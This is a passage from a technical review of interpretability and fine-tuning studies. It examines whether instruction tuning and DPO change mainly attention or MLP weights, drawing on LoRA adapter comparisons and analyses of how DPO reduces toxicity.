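Base models also have to decide whether to believe a prompt or agree with a user when they continue a text. If tuning creates new heads at all, it more likely creates them for working out what task an instruction describes. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared how models infer a task from instructions with how they infer it from examples.

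They used function vectors, which trigger a task when added to the residual stream. To find the heads that produce them, they averaged each head's output over prompts that the model answered correctly. They then inserted that average while the model read a prompt with no useful task information, such as one with shuffled answers, and scored the head by

score = p(correct answer, with the average inserted) − p(correct answer)

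The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the top 20 heads. It was computed separately for instructions and for worked examples, on about 50 simple tasks such as giving antonyms or capital cities.

Instructions and examples mostly rely on different heads. Of the two top-20 lists, 7 heads were the same in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, and these numbers were identical in the base and tuned versions. What moved was the position of the heads found only with instructions. In the base models they were on average several layers deeper than the heads for examples, and in the tuned models at almost the same depth. The scores changed too:

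| Average score of the top 20 heads (percentage points) | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, instructions | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, examples | 1.39 | 2.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, examples | 1.36 | 1.47 |

In the 8B model, only the instruction heads' average score rose much, whereas in the 3B model the averages for both kinds of head nearly or fully doubled. Davidson and colleagues suggest that tuning introduces an alternative way of inferring tasks, which is the closest any of these studies comes to claiming that tuning creates new heads. But no instruction head has much effect alone. Average scores are below one percentage point, so a head could enter the top 20 because its effect grew slightly, without acquiring a new function. The heads were also chosen separately for each model, so the averages don't track individual heads.

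Base models could already carry out many of these instructions. With the five best wordings for each task, accuracy rose after tuning from 77 to 85 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 82 to 84 per cent in OLMo-2-7B. Yet in OLMo, vectors from instructions became clearly more effective after supervised tuning and again after DPO, while a final stage of reinforcement learning added little. Tuning seems to have made the task signal stronger or easier to extract, even where it hardly improved accuracy.

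In three base models, adding the vector taken from the tuned model also brought accuracy close to the level it produces in the tuned model. The later layers of those base models could therefore already use the signal, as in Sun and colleagues' steering experiment. In the Llama-3.2 models, the vectors had little effect or slightly reduced accuracy. All of these experiments use head outputs, not weights.

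In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for heads whose output, read through the model's vocabulary, names the task. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has to give Japan's capital, for instance, head 25 in layer 16 produces words like "cities". On average, 73 per cent of these lexical task heads were the same for instructions and for examples, which seems at first to contradict the finding that the two use different heads.

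The two studies select heads differently. Yang and colleagues accept a head if, in at least 10 per cent of prompts, at least one of its ten top words is on a list of terms for the task. They make a separate list of heads for each task and don't require a head to affect the answer. Davidson and colleagues select heads by their effect on the answer, averaged over tasks. The two methods find largely separate sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so both results can be true.

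Lexical task heads affect answers, at least as a group. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over prompts that specify a task, scaled them up and inserted them into a prompt that gives only "Japan:". This recovered 10 to 90 per cent of performance, depending on the task. Outputs from a related task, such as naming Japan's currency, did not have the same effect. Amplifying the heads also corrected some of the model's wrong answers. In a coding test, moderately amplifying heads associated with Python made the model switch from JavaScript to Python 90 per cent of the time, but amplifying them too much made it repeat the word "Python".

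All of this happened in models with fixed weights. The same head that writes "cities" for one prompt writes "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker, and it can be active enough to produce the right answer with one wording but not with another. If a change of wording can make the head active enough, so can a tuned MLP that passes it a clearer signal. The 13 models in the study include base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, but the 73 per cent figure comes from comparing prompts within one tuned model, so it doesn't show whether tuning created the heads.

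### Differences between model families

The evidence that tuning keeps existing heads is strongest for Llama, which appears in all of these studies. Gemma kept the most heads in the knowledge-conflict test and Qwen the fewest, but Pandere and colleagues did not test whether the differences between families were larger than chance would produce. Their models also have only 3 to 4 billion weights. Results varied within the Llama family too, since vectors from the tuned model steered the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but not the base versions of the Llama-3.2 models.

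The knowledge-conflict heads would be good candidates for a direct test of the weights, because tuning changes the model's behaviour so much. In the tuned Llama-3.2-3B, one could restore the base weights of the top context and memory heads, along with the keys and values they share with neighbouring heads. If the tuned model then followed one-line false claims about 67 per cent of the time instead of 26, those attention weights would carry the change. If the rate stayed near 26 per cent, the heads would be working as before on different inputs, or later layers would be using their output differently.

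## Training only the attention weights or only the MLP weights

Researchers can also tune one copy of a model with its MLPs frozen and another with its attention weights frozen, then compare the two. Almost all of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and trains small corrections to them, called adapters. In direct comparisons on instruction data, code, maths and documents, MLP adapters learned more than attention adapters, including in two cases where both had nearly equal numbers of parameters. This is good evidence that MLPs are the better place for an adapter, but it doesn't show which weights carry the changes made by ordinary tuning.

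### From attention adapters to adapters everywhere

The early habit of training only attention began with Hu and colleagues, who didn't test adapters on the MLP weights, so their results don't show whether attention is the better choice. On GLUE, a set of short language tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, RoBERTa-base averaged 87.2 with attention adapters of 0.3 million parameters and 86.4 when all 125 million of its weights were trained. DeBERTa XXL, with 1.5 billion weights, averaged 91.3 with attention adapters and 91.1 with full training. The full-training scores came from earlier papers, so small differences mean little, but attention adapters were clearly enough for these tasks.

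Other researchers kept training only the attention matrices for years. *LoRTA* (2024), which builds adapters from low-rank tensors, does this and cites Hu and colleagues as evidence that it works.

There was already evidence against training only the attention weights for text generation. In *QLoRA* (2023), Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues tuned LLaMA 7B on the Alpaca instructions with adapters on different sets of matrices, including all of attention, all of the MLPs, and both. They scored the answers by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. Only adapters on every linear layer matched full training. Leaving out the MLPs also saved very little memory, since in their example with a 7B model the adapters took up 26 megabytes, compared with about 5,000 for the compressed base model.

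In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) used harder tasks than GLUE-style classification, which they considered trivial for modern language models. They tuned Llama-2-7B on 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, then tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 automatically checked Python problems. At ranks 16, 64 and 256, attention adapters did worse than MLP adapters, and most of the gain from training both came from the MLPs. Biderman and colleagues call this potential evidence that learning under LoRA happens mainly in the MLPs, at least on their data.

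The adapters compared had equal rank, however, which gave the MLP adapters about 38 per cent more parameters in this model. Larger adapters scored higher on this task. With adapters on all modules, the HumanEval score after four passes through the data rose from 35.8 per cent at rank 16 to 41.7 at rank 64 and 49.8 at rank 256. Part of the MLP adapters' advantage could therefore have come from their extra parameters.

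Practice has since shifted to putting adapters on all modules, which Biderman and colleagues described as best practice in 2024. Hugging Face, which maintains widely used open-source training software, recommends the same in its guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results. Its reproduction tests adapters on all layers against full training, so it doesn't compare attention-only with MLP-only training.

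### Llama and Qwen with equal-sized adapters

In September 2025, John Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines published a comparison that controlled for adapter size. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model. They trained mainly on Tulu3, a broad collection of instructions and responses, and OpenThoughts3, a collection of worked reasoning.

They tried a range of learning rates for every configuration and compared the best results, because a poorly chosen rate can make one module look worse than it is. In their experiments, the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full training. They measured log loss, the average negative log of the probability that the model assigns to each correct token, because it gives smoother results than scoring generated answers.

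Attention adapters did clearly worse than MLP adapters in both models, and adding attention adapters to MLP adapters did not improve results. In Llama, attention adapters of rank 256 also did worse than MLP adapters of rank 128, although the two have almost the same number of parameters. The team reports this matched comparison only for Llama. For Qwen, they gave every expert its own adapter and divided the rank by eight, the number of experts active for each token.

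Attention adapters again did worse than MLP adapters in two further tests, and MLP adapters alone did about as well as both together. One test trained rank-256 adapters on a small subset of OpenThoughts3. The other used reinforcement learning on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The model wrote several answers to each problem and received a reward for correct ones, and training raised the probability of answers that scored above the average for that problem.

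A lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation for the result of the reinforcement learning test. Thinking Machines estimates that about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each provide at most 320,000 bits of information, one for each answer. Even at rank 1, attention adapters on Llama-3.1-8B have about 850,000 parameters, which should have been enough to store that information. The MLP adapters therefore probably made the task easier to learn in some other way.

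### The parameter count

With r × (rows + columns) parameters per adapter, the four attention matrices in a Llama-3.1-8B block need

r × (8,192 + 5,120 + 5,120 + 8,192) = 26,624r

and the three MLP matrices need

r × 3 × (4,096 + 14,336) = 55,296r

Over 32 blocks at rank 256, that makes 218 million parameters for attention, compared with the 0.25 billion that Thinking Machines reports. The other calculated totals are also slightly below the reported ones. An adapter on the output projection, a 4,096 × 128,256 matrix, accounts for the difference. At rank 256, it adds 256 × (4,096 + 128,256), or about 34 million, parameters.

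| Adapters | Rank | Attention and MLP matrices only (millions) | With an output adapter (millions) | Reported total (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 256 | 218 | 252 | 0.25 |
| MLP | 256 | 453 | 487 | 0.49 |
| Both | 256 | 671 | 705 | 0.70 |
| MLP | 128 | 226 | 243 | 0.24 |

All four reported totals fit. Also, 0.25 and 0.49 add up to 0.74 rather than 0.70, which suggests that both figures include the same extra piece. Thinking Machines doesn't mention an output adapter, so this is an inference from the arithmetic. An adapter on the embedding matrix would be the same size and fit equally well.

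The main result holds whether or not the team trained such an adapter. If they did, the attention-only runs were not strictly attention-only, and some of the learned changes could be in the output projection. But the MLP runs would have had the same kind of adapter, so it can't easily explain why the MLP runs did better. If the team only counted the extra parameters and didn't train them, the comparison is between 218 million parameters for attention and 226 million for the MLPs, a difference of 4 per cent.

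*Method comparison*, from Hugging Face's adapter-training library PEFT, describes a smaller test designed to check the Thinking Machines claim. The parameter counts are consistent with Llama-3.2-3B.

| Matrices trained | Rank | Parameters (millions) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and value | 32 | 9.2 | 48.2 |
| MLP | 8 | 7.6 | 50.3 |
| MLP | 10 | 9.5 | 51.3 |
| MLP | 12 | 11.4 | 52.2 |
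| MLP | 32 | 30.3 | 54.8 |

The MLP adapters scored 3.1 points higher than attention adapters of nearly equal size. At rank 8, they had 17 per cent fewer parameters than the attention adapters and still scored 2.1 points higher. Scores rose steadily with rank, which suggests that they aren't just noise. But the developer ran this test on their own machine before the official run and reports one score per setting. The attention adapters also left out the key and output matrices, so the test is a better measure of the library's default setting than of attention as a whole.

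### Why MLP adapters might learn more easily

Thinking Machines suggests an explanation based on how training on one token affects the prediction of another. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of token i with respect to the trainable weights. After a small step of gradient descent that makes token j more likely, the log-probability of token i changes roughly in proportion to

K(i, j) = gᵢ · gⱼ

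This dot product is a sum over weights, so it splits into a part for attention and a part for the MLPs:

K = K_attention + K_MLP

The layers with the most weights typically contribute most to the sum. If the MLP part makes up most of K, training only the MLPs should start out almost the same as training the whole model, while training only attention should not. The results match both predictions.

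The smaller size of attention's part can't be the full explanation. If K_attention were just a scaled-down copy of K, a higher learning rate would make up for the difference, and Thinking Machines had already chosen the best rate for each configuration. Attention's part must also have a different pattern, perhaps one in which learning from one example helps less with others, but the team didn't measure this.

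Training only the MLP weights may work better because MLPs have more weights, rather than because of what they compute. If so, training only the attention weights should work better in a model with most of its weights in attention. Experiments on Llama and Qwen can't distinguish these explanations because both models have most of their weights in MLPs.

*Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) instead attributes a similar result to the MLP's function. When adapters were trained to memorise documents, attention adapters consistently did worst, scoring 0.02 to 0.09 lower than MLP adapters in ROUGE-L (on a scale from 0 to 1). The paper takes this as consistent with the view that adapters of this kind store facts in the MLPs and do not redirect attention. That seems plausible for facts but may not carry over to instruction tuning, since following an instruction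 to answer in French, for example, requires little new factual knowledge.

These experiments also differ on whether it helps to train attention adapters alongside MLP adapters. Thinking Machines reads the QLoRA results as showing that training both beat training the MLPs alone, but its own experiments found the two roughly equal. In the document experiment, MLP adapters alone did better in most settings. This last result is odd because the larger set includes the same MLP adapters, and the attention adapters could in principle have no effect. The difference must come from how training proceeds or how well the result generalises, not from what the adapters can represent.

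### Refusal training with one MLP matrix

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) report the closest experiment on alignment data in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*. They trained three reasoning models on harmful requests paired with refusals, which usually makes such models safer but worse at reasoning. They therefore judged each adapter by the trade-off between the two. They measured safety on 310 harmful requests, using a separate model to judge whether the responses were safe, and reasoning on standard maths, science and coding tests.

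In the 14B model, rank-1 adapters on the MLPs alone gave about the same trade-off as rank-1 adapters on both modules. Training only the up matrices did as well as training the whole MLP, and better on the two coding tests. Training only the gate or down matrices gave a worse trade-off. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained the up matrices in only 16 of the 48 layers, using the middle layers did almost as well as using all 48, while using early or late layers did noticeably worse. The model's dimensions imply that the adapters in those 16 layers have only about 300,000 parameters.

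A very small change in the MLPs can teach these models to refuse. Xue and Mirzasoleiman left attention-only training for future work, so it is unknown whether a change in attention could do the same. An adapter can also achieve a better trade-off by disturbing the model's reasoning less, without making refusals easier to learn. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman tuned Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruct model without long reasoning, LoRA no longer offered a good trade-off between safety and other abilities.

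The importance of the up matrix fits the transplant experiments by Sun and colleagues, where the down matrix also mattered least. Similarly, when Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained facts into compressed models in *In-Cell Learning*, the gate and up matrices absorbed 130 bits per million trainable parameters and the down matrix absorbed 72. The three studies used very different tasks, and they don't agree on every matrix, since the gate matrix did badly in the refusal experiment. But they all suggest that changing when and how strongly existing neurons fire is often more effective than changing what those neurons write.

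### Preference data

A limited search found no experiment that compares attention-only with MLP-only training under DPO or another form of preference tuning. *OI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how easily misleading directives influence models, includes a DPO run with rank-64 LoRA adapters on all seven attention and MLP matrices in each block, but no run with adapters on fewer matrices for comparison.

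The reinforcement learning test on MATH is probably the closest substitute for a test of preference tuning, since preference tuning with a reward model also raises the probability of answers that score well. But the reward in the MATH test was for correct mathematics rather than for answers that people prefer.

The results for supervised training may not apply to DPO. Supervised training also teaches the model to produce the words about a response's topic, whereas in DPO whatever the preferred and rejected answers share largely cancels out of the gradient. The remaining difference might be tone, length or caution, and the best module for learning that may differ from the best module for learning to write code.

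### What a restricted run can prove

If a model learns a task with its attention weights frozen, some change to the MLP weights alone can produce the behaviour. Training all the weights may still find a different solution. A toy model with two weights shows why.

Even if attention weights and MLP weights can each learn a task alone, that doesn't determine how much each contributes when both are trained. For example, suppose a model's output is a + 3m, where a is an attention weight and m is an MLP weight. Both start at zero, and training must bring the output to 1. Training either weight alone works, giving a = 1 or m = 1/3. When both are trained, gradient descent moves m three times as far as a and stops at a = 0.1 and m = 0.3, so m supplies 90 per cent of the output. Adam, which takes steps of similar size for both weights, would stop near a = m = 0.25, with m supplying 75 per cent.

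Xue and Mirzasoleiman's refusal experiments show such a difference. Rank-1 adapters made the models about as safe as full training did, but full training of the 14B model didn't produce such compact updates. Its updates had stable ranks of roughly 40 to 100 in most layers, so it had changed the matrices in many directions at once.

Failure is equally hard to interpret. Attention adapters may do badly alone because they depend on signals that only a tuned MLP provides, such as a feature it adds to the instruction tokens for an attention head to read. In that case, attention could still contribute when both modules train together. Likewise, if MLP adapters alone do as well as both, the attention adapters may still contribute in the joint run, since training might spread across both modules changes that the MLPs could have learned alone.

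LoRA makes it easy to check how much the attention and MLP updates each contribute, because the adapters stay separate from the original weights. After training adapters on every matrix, an experimenter could switch off only those on attention, measure how much of the new behaviour disappears, and then do the same for the MLPs. This would show what each module contributed to one joint run, although full fine-tuning could distribute the changes differently. Thinking Machines doesn't report such a test.

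### Loss and behaviour

Log loss is a poor measure of whether a model behaves as people want, because it averages over every token. Suppose a refusal is 200 tokens long and its first token determines whether the model refuses or complies. One adapter gives that token a probability of 95 per cent and another gives it 50 per cent, but they predict the rest equally well. Their average losses differ by

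log(0.95 / 0.50) / 200 ≈ 0.003

Thinking Machines gives about 0.69 as a typical loss per token, so the difference is less than 0.5% of the loss. Yet one model refuses almost every time and the other refuses half the time. An adapter can also lower its loss much more than this by predicting topic words better, without following instructions more reliably.

Liu and colleagues trained a model on eight Python libraries, one at a time. Accuracy rose by 10.7 points where the model's prior knowledge of a library was weak, but by only 2.7 points where it was strongest, even though the training loss fell normally there too.

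The other measures in these comparisons are closer to behaviour, but they mostly test ability. HumanEval checks whether code runs correctly, and the reward on MATH checks whether an answer is right. ROUGE-L on Alpaca measures responses to instructions, but a response can share many words with the reference and still break an instruction to avoid commas. A better test could take attention and MLP adapters of equal size from those Thinking Machines trained on Tulu3 and run both on IFEval. If the models with attention adapters followed instructions as often as those with MLP adapters, despite their higher loss, the MLPs' advantage would lie mainly in predicting the content of the responses.

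## Where preference tuning makes its changes

Researchers have traced the effects of preference tuning most closely in models that DPO made less toxic. Two studies of this case attribute the change to very small shifts across many MLP neurons, but neither measured what attention contributed. In released models that had both supervised training and DPO, DPO changed far fewer weights, and it changed a similar fraction of every attention and MLP matrix. The limited evidence so far gives no sign that preference tuning shifts the balance of changes between attention and MLP weights.

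### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 blocks and 4,096 neurons in each MLP. They applied DPO to the pretrained model without instruction tuning it first, so the update they examined comes from preference tuning alone.

To find how the model represents toxicity, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a single direction in the residual stream. They used 561,808 labelled online comments and gave the probe the average of each comment's final-layer token vectors. It classified 94 per cent of held-out comments correctly.

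They then searched the MLPs for neurons whose writing weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe, and kept the closest 128. When projected onto the vocabulary, the writing weights of one neuron in layer 19 favour swear words as well as "garbage" and "trash", and those of a neuron in layer 12 favour "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

These directions affect what the model writes. Lee and colleagues gave it 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text and scored the results with an automated toxicity detector. The average score was 0.453 without intervention, 0.305 when they subtracted the layer-19 neuron's writing vector from the final residual stream, and 0.245 when they subtracted the probe's direction instead.

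The DPO training set contained 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's own, and the rejected one came from steering the model towards text that a classifier labels toxic. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs and lowered the toxicity score to 0.208. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose slightly from 21.7 to 23.3.

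The same probe steered the generation of the rejected continuations, so it is not very surprising that DPO moved the model away from the probe's direction. Training on preferences about helpfulness or tone might produce changes less clearly tied to one direction, because no single direction helped generate those preferences.

### An offset made of small changes

DPO barely changed the toxic neurons' weights. Every parameter in the model, including those in the attention heads, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The neurons still promoted the same words, but they fired less.

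Lee and colleagues attribute this to a change in the neurons' input. They found that after DPO, the residual stream reaching the neurons had shifted in a consistent direction, which they call an offset, and matched the neurons' detecting weights less well. The model had learned to bypass the toxic neurons but kept the ability to write toxic text. When they reactivated some of these neurons, the model produced toxic text again.

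Where does the offset come from? A neuron with activation m and writing weights v adds mv to the residual stream. If tuning turns these into m′ and v′, the neuron's contribution changes by

m′v′ − mv = (m′ − m)v + m′(v′ − v)

The term (m′ − m)v comes from the change in how strongly the neuron fires, and m′(v′ − v) comes from the change in what it writes. To explain the offset, Lee and colleagues looked at the writing weights of neurons in earlier layers. Most of these weights had moved in the opposite direction to the offset.

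This makes sense for GPT-2 because its activation function (GELU) gives most inactive neurons a slightly negative activation instead of zero. When a neuron's activation is negative, moving its writing vector away from the offset shifts its output towards the offset. For example, if 4,000 neurons each have an activation of −0.05, and each one's writing vector moves by 0.001 away from the offset, each neuron adds only 0.00005 along the offset, but together they add 0.2.

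The same arithmetic may not apply to newer models. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found that 87 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 medium have a negative average activation, compared with about 50 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. In these larger models, moving every writing vector in one direction would produce contributions that largely cancel.

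Lee and colleagues suggest that the weights moved so little because DPO penalises departures from the reference model. The training settings could also explain much of it. The team used RMSprop, which scales its steps much as Adam does, with a learning rate of 0.000001 and four pairs per step. Six thousand pairs make 1,500 steps, so a typical weight could move by only about 0.0015 even if every step went in the same direction. A supervised run with those settings would also have barely changed the weights.

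### The contribution of attention

The offset that Lee and colleagues measured includes attention output. They compared the two models' residual streams just before the toxic neuron's MLP, after the attention heads in that block and all earlier blocks had written to them. But they looked for the source of the offset only in the MLP weights that write to the residual stream. If DPO had changed some value or output matrices so that heads added a small extra vector to every token, the result would also be a consistent shift, and their analysis would not have attributed it to attention.

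Their measure doesn't give the MLPs' share of the offset either. Cosine similarity shows that the changes in the writing weights align with the offset in direction, but not how much of its length they contribute.

DPO's loss helps to explain why there is a consistent offset at all. *MetaSteer* works through the simplest case, in which a preferred and a rejected answer first differ at a single token. Write h for the model's final vector at that position, and e⁺ and e⁻ for the output embeddings of the two tokens. The difference between their log-probabilities is then

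log p(preferred) − log p(rejected) = h · (e⁺ − e⁻)

so the gradient with respect to h points along e⁺ − e⁻ whatever the prompt. When many pairs contrast harmless words with swear words, these gradients have much in common, and *MetaSteer* (2026) accordingly describes DPO as adding roughly one fixed direction to the model's vectors. Either attention or the MLPs could supply such a direction. *MetaSteer*'s own method uses preference data to train a low-rank change to the attention projections.

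### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang and colleagues tested whether DPO reduces toxicity by dampening toxic neurons. They applied DPO to four pretrained models with the same preference pairs, then went back to each original model and set the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. This adds the term (m′ − m)v from the equation above for those neurons without changing any weights. If DPO works by dampening these neurons, toxicity should fall nearly as far as it did with DPO.

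| | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of the original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Original with 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's effect (%) | 23.9 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 16.5 |
| Original with all toxicity-reducing neurons patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
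| Share of DPO's effect (%) | 121 | 85 | 94 | 117 |
| Original with all toxicity-raising neurons patched | 0.853 | 0.536 | 0.686 | 0.611 |

(The scores come from a different toxicity detector, so they aren't comparable with those of Lee and colleagues.)

The toxic neurons explain at most a quarter of the effect in GPT-2 and almost none in Llama and Gemma. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that DPO works mainly by reducing the activations of a few toxic neurons. It is less of a problem for the idea that DPO adds an offset to the residual stream, since the offset would also change the activations of many other neurons.

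Yang and colleagues next measured how much each neuron writes along the probe's direction before and after DPO. Between 52 and 58 per cent of neurons wrote less in the toxic direction afterwards, and the rest wrote more. They sorted the neurons that wrote less into four groups, by whether a neuron's writing weights point towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. Patching all four groups together reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did, or more.

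Yang and colleagues conclude that these four groups replicate DPO's effect, but they selected the neurons by the result they were testing for. The groups contain every neuron whose change lowered toxicity and none whose change raised it. DPO produced both kinds of change, and patching only the neurons that raised toxicity made every model more toxic. If the two effects simply added up, the net result would be 84 per cent of DPO's effect in Mistral, 70 in Llama, 29 in GPT-2 and 12 in Gemma. These numbers are rough because toxicity scores don't simply add up, but they suggest that much of DPO's effect could come from elsewhere in at least two of the models. Patching every neuron at once would have measured the net effect, but Yang and colleagues don't report that test.

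Yang and colleagues report that neurons pointing towards toxicity became less active, while those pointing away became more active. In their four groups, this pattern follows from how they defined the groups. The writing weights hardly changed, so a neuron that points towards toxicity can only write less of it by becoming less active, and any such neuron in the groups must show the pattern. Across all neurons, they found almost no correlation between the change in activation and alignment with the probe (0.001 to 0.004), and they describe the shifts as largely random. A slight correlation across several hundred thousand neurons could still add up to a real effect.

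An experiment that doesn't use the DPO model gives better evidence that small, widespread changes in MLP activations are enough to reduce toxicity. Yang and colleagues adjusted the activations of 55 per cent of the neurons in each original model by 1 per cent, down if the neuron pointed towards toxicity and up if it pointed away. For negative activations, they reversed the sign of the adjustment. The toxicity scores were 0.203 for GPT-2, 0.241 for Llama, 0.216 for Gemma and 0.125 for Mistral, all as low as DPO's or lower. This shows one way to make a model less toxic, but DPO may do it differently.

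Neither study establishes which weights changed. Yang and colleagues patched activations, which include the effects of changes in earlier modules, so patching the MLP neurons could have lowered toxicity even if DPO had altered only attention weights. Restoring the original attention weights in the tuned GPT-2, and in a separate test the original MLP weights, would distinguish their contributions with little compute.

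### Singular directions of a preference update

In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on all seven attention and MLP matrices in each block. They then applied singular value decomposition to each update, rather than to the full weight matrices before and after tuning, as He and Cao had done. Because they analyzed the updates directly, activations can't confuse the result in the same way.

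They split the update into two parts, one containing the directions with the 16 largest singular values and the other containing the remaining 48. They call these the spectral head and the residual tail, but this section uses "leading part" and "remainder" to avoid confusion with attention heads. The two parts add up exactly to the original update, and each can be loaded into the base model as a separate adapter.

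Zhang and colleagues tracked the weight updates of Qwen2.5-0.5B during training. The largest singular value of the update grew from 0.0014 at step 31 to 0.0170 at step 837, which they interpret as the update becoming concentrated in a few leading directions. They report the same pattern in 12 combinations of model, data and training method, with methods including DPO and a form of reinforcement learning.

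The concentration was mild in that first run. Effective rank, a measure based on entropy, would be 64 if all 64 singular values were equal and 1 if a single one dominated. The median over all matrices fell from 43.6 to 41.5, then settled at 42.0. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the analysis on supervised tuning, so their results don't show whether the pattern is specific to preference tuning.

To see what each part does, they trained two DPO adapters on puzzles whose answers a program can check. The "direct" run's data favoured short, simple tasks, while the "deliberate" run's favoured tasks that need several steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on tasks like those in training, tasks that need more than the training covered, and traps designed to catch shortcuts.

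| Loaded into the base model | Familiar tasks | New kinds of task | Traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.1 | 8.6 | 32.9 |
| Direct run, whole update | 22.6 | 6.3 | 50.6 |
| Direct run, leading part | 0.7 | 4.8 | 21.2 |
| Direct run, remainder | 15.7 | 8.9 | 31.9 |
| Deliberate run, whole update | 21.0 | 1.3 | 46.0 |
| Deliberate run, leading part | 2.6 | 17.5 | 45.4 |
| Deliberate run, remainder | 15.9 | 8.3 | 29.9 |

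The leading part alone changes the model a lot, while the remainder alone barely changes it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the leading part carries the dominant behavioural effect. Its effect is larger, but on familiar tasks the leading part alone nearly destroys the model's ability to answer. Adding the remainder raises accuracy in the direct run from 0.7 to 22.6 per cent, so the gain on familiar tasks requires both parts. The leading part alone comes close to reproducing the effect of the whole update only on the traps in the deliberate run.

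They then swapped parts between runs. An adapter with one run's leading part and the other's remainder behaved most like that leading part alone, differing by an average of about 3 percentage points across six test scores. It was not much like either complete model. The mixture with the direct run's leading part differed from the complete direct model by 18 points and from the complete deliberate model by 19. So a remainder from another run can't replace the original, which suggests that the two parts of an update are fitted to each other.

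Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping only one part of the update after every training step. With only the leading part, accuracy on familiar tasks in the direct run reached 16.3 per cent, compared with 27.8 for normal training (averaged over two wordings). They take this as evidence that the remainder is necessary for learning. But an ordinary rank-16 adapter also has only 16 directions, and in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiments even rank 1 was enough to teach refusals. Rewriting the adapter's matrices after every step may have disrupted the optimiser, whose running averages were computed for the old matrices. A plain rank-16 run would have been a useful control.

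Training with only the remainder gave exactly the base model's scores on every type of task. This is probably due more to the procedure than to the remainder itself, because deleting the 16 strongest directions after each step removes most of what the model has just learned.

All of these operations treat attention and MLPs together. Zhang and colleagues decomposed each matrix separately, but they reported medians over all the matrices and always loaded the same part of every matrix at once. They note that their analysis doesn't locate the attention heads or MLP features involved. This question needs a test that loads only the attention updates or only the MLP updates, which their adapters would make easy.

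### Supervised and preference updates compared

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after each stage of tuning. In Tulu 3, a tuned version of Llama-3.1, DPO left 81.4 per cent of the weights unchanged in the 8B model and 95.2 per cent in the 70B model. The supervised stages they examined left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.

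They also measured the unchanged fraction in each type of matrix for DPO and found it similar in all of them except the normalisation layers, which hardly changed at all. This is the most direct evidence on whether DPO concentrates its changes in one module, and it suggests that DPO doesn't.

However, the models are stored in BF16, the 16-bit format that erased most of Sandha and colleagues' update, so the updates that appear sparse could be dense, with most changes too small to survive rounding. Counting changed weights also doesn't measure how far they moved.

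Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether training only the weights that DPO had changed was enough by restarting from the original model and updating just those weights. Every weight in the resulting model was within 0.0001 of its value in the fully trained model. The new model averaged 41.9 on five reasoning and knowledge tests, compared with 40.3 for the fully trained one. This shows that DPO can work without updating most weights, but it doesn't show that DPO can leave either attention or the MLPs unchanged, because the selected weights are spread across both.

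The contrast between supervised training and DPO in these models may have little to do with preferences themselves. DPO started from the supervised model rather than the base model, and it used different data and settings. Mukherjee and colleagues think the main cause is that DPO trains on text to which the model already assigns high probability. The penalty for moving away from the reference model seems to matter less, since SimPO, a preference method without this penalty, left 86.5 per cent of the weights unchanged. This result also counts against Lee and colleagues' explanation for the small changes in GPT-2.

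OLMo-2-7B's behaviour shows a similar contrast between stages. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tests how well the model recalls information from its prompt. Failures fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after supervised tuning, then to 49 after DPO. DPO again came second, when there were fewer failures left to correct.

A fair comparison would train the same starting model both ways. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a later model in the family, does this with an instruction-tuned model. DPO improved results, while further supervised training on the preferred answers alone lowered every test score. Evidently, what the model learns depends on the contrast with the rejected answers. But the comparison covers test scores, so it doesn't show whether the two kinds of training changed different modules.

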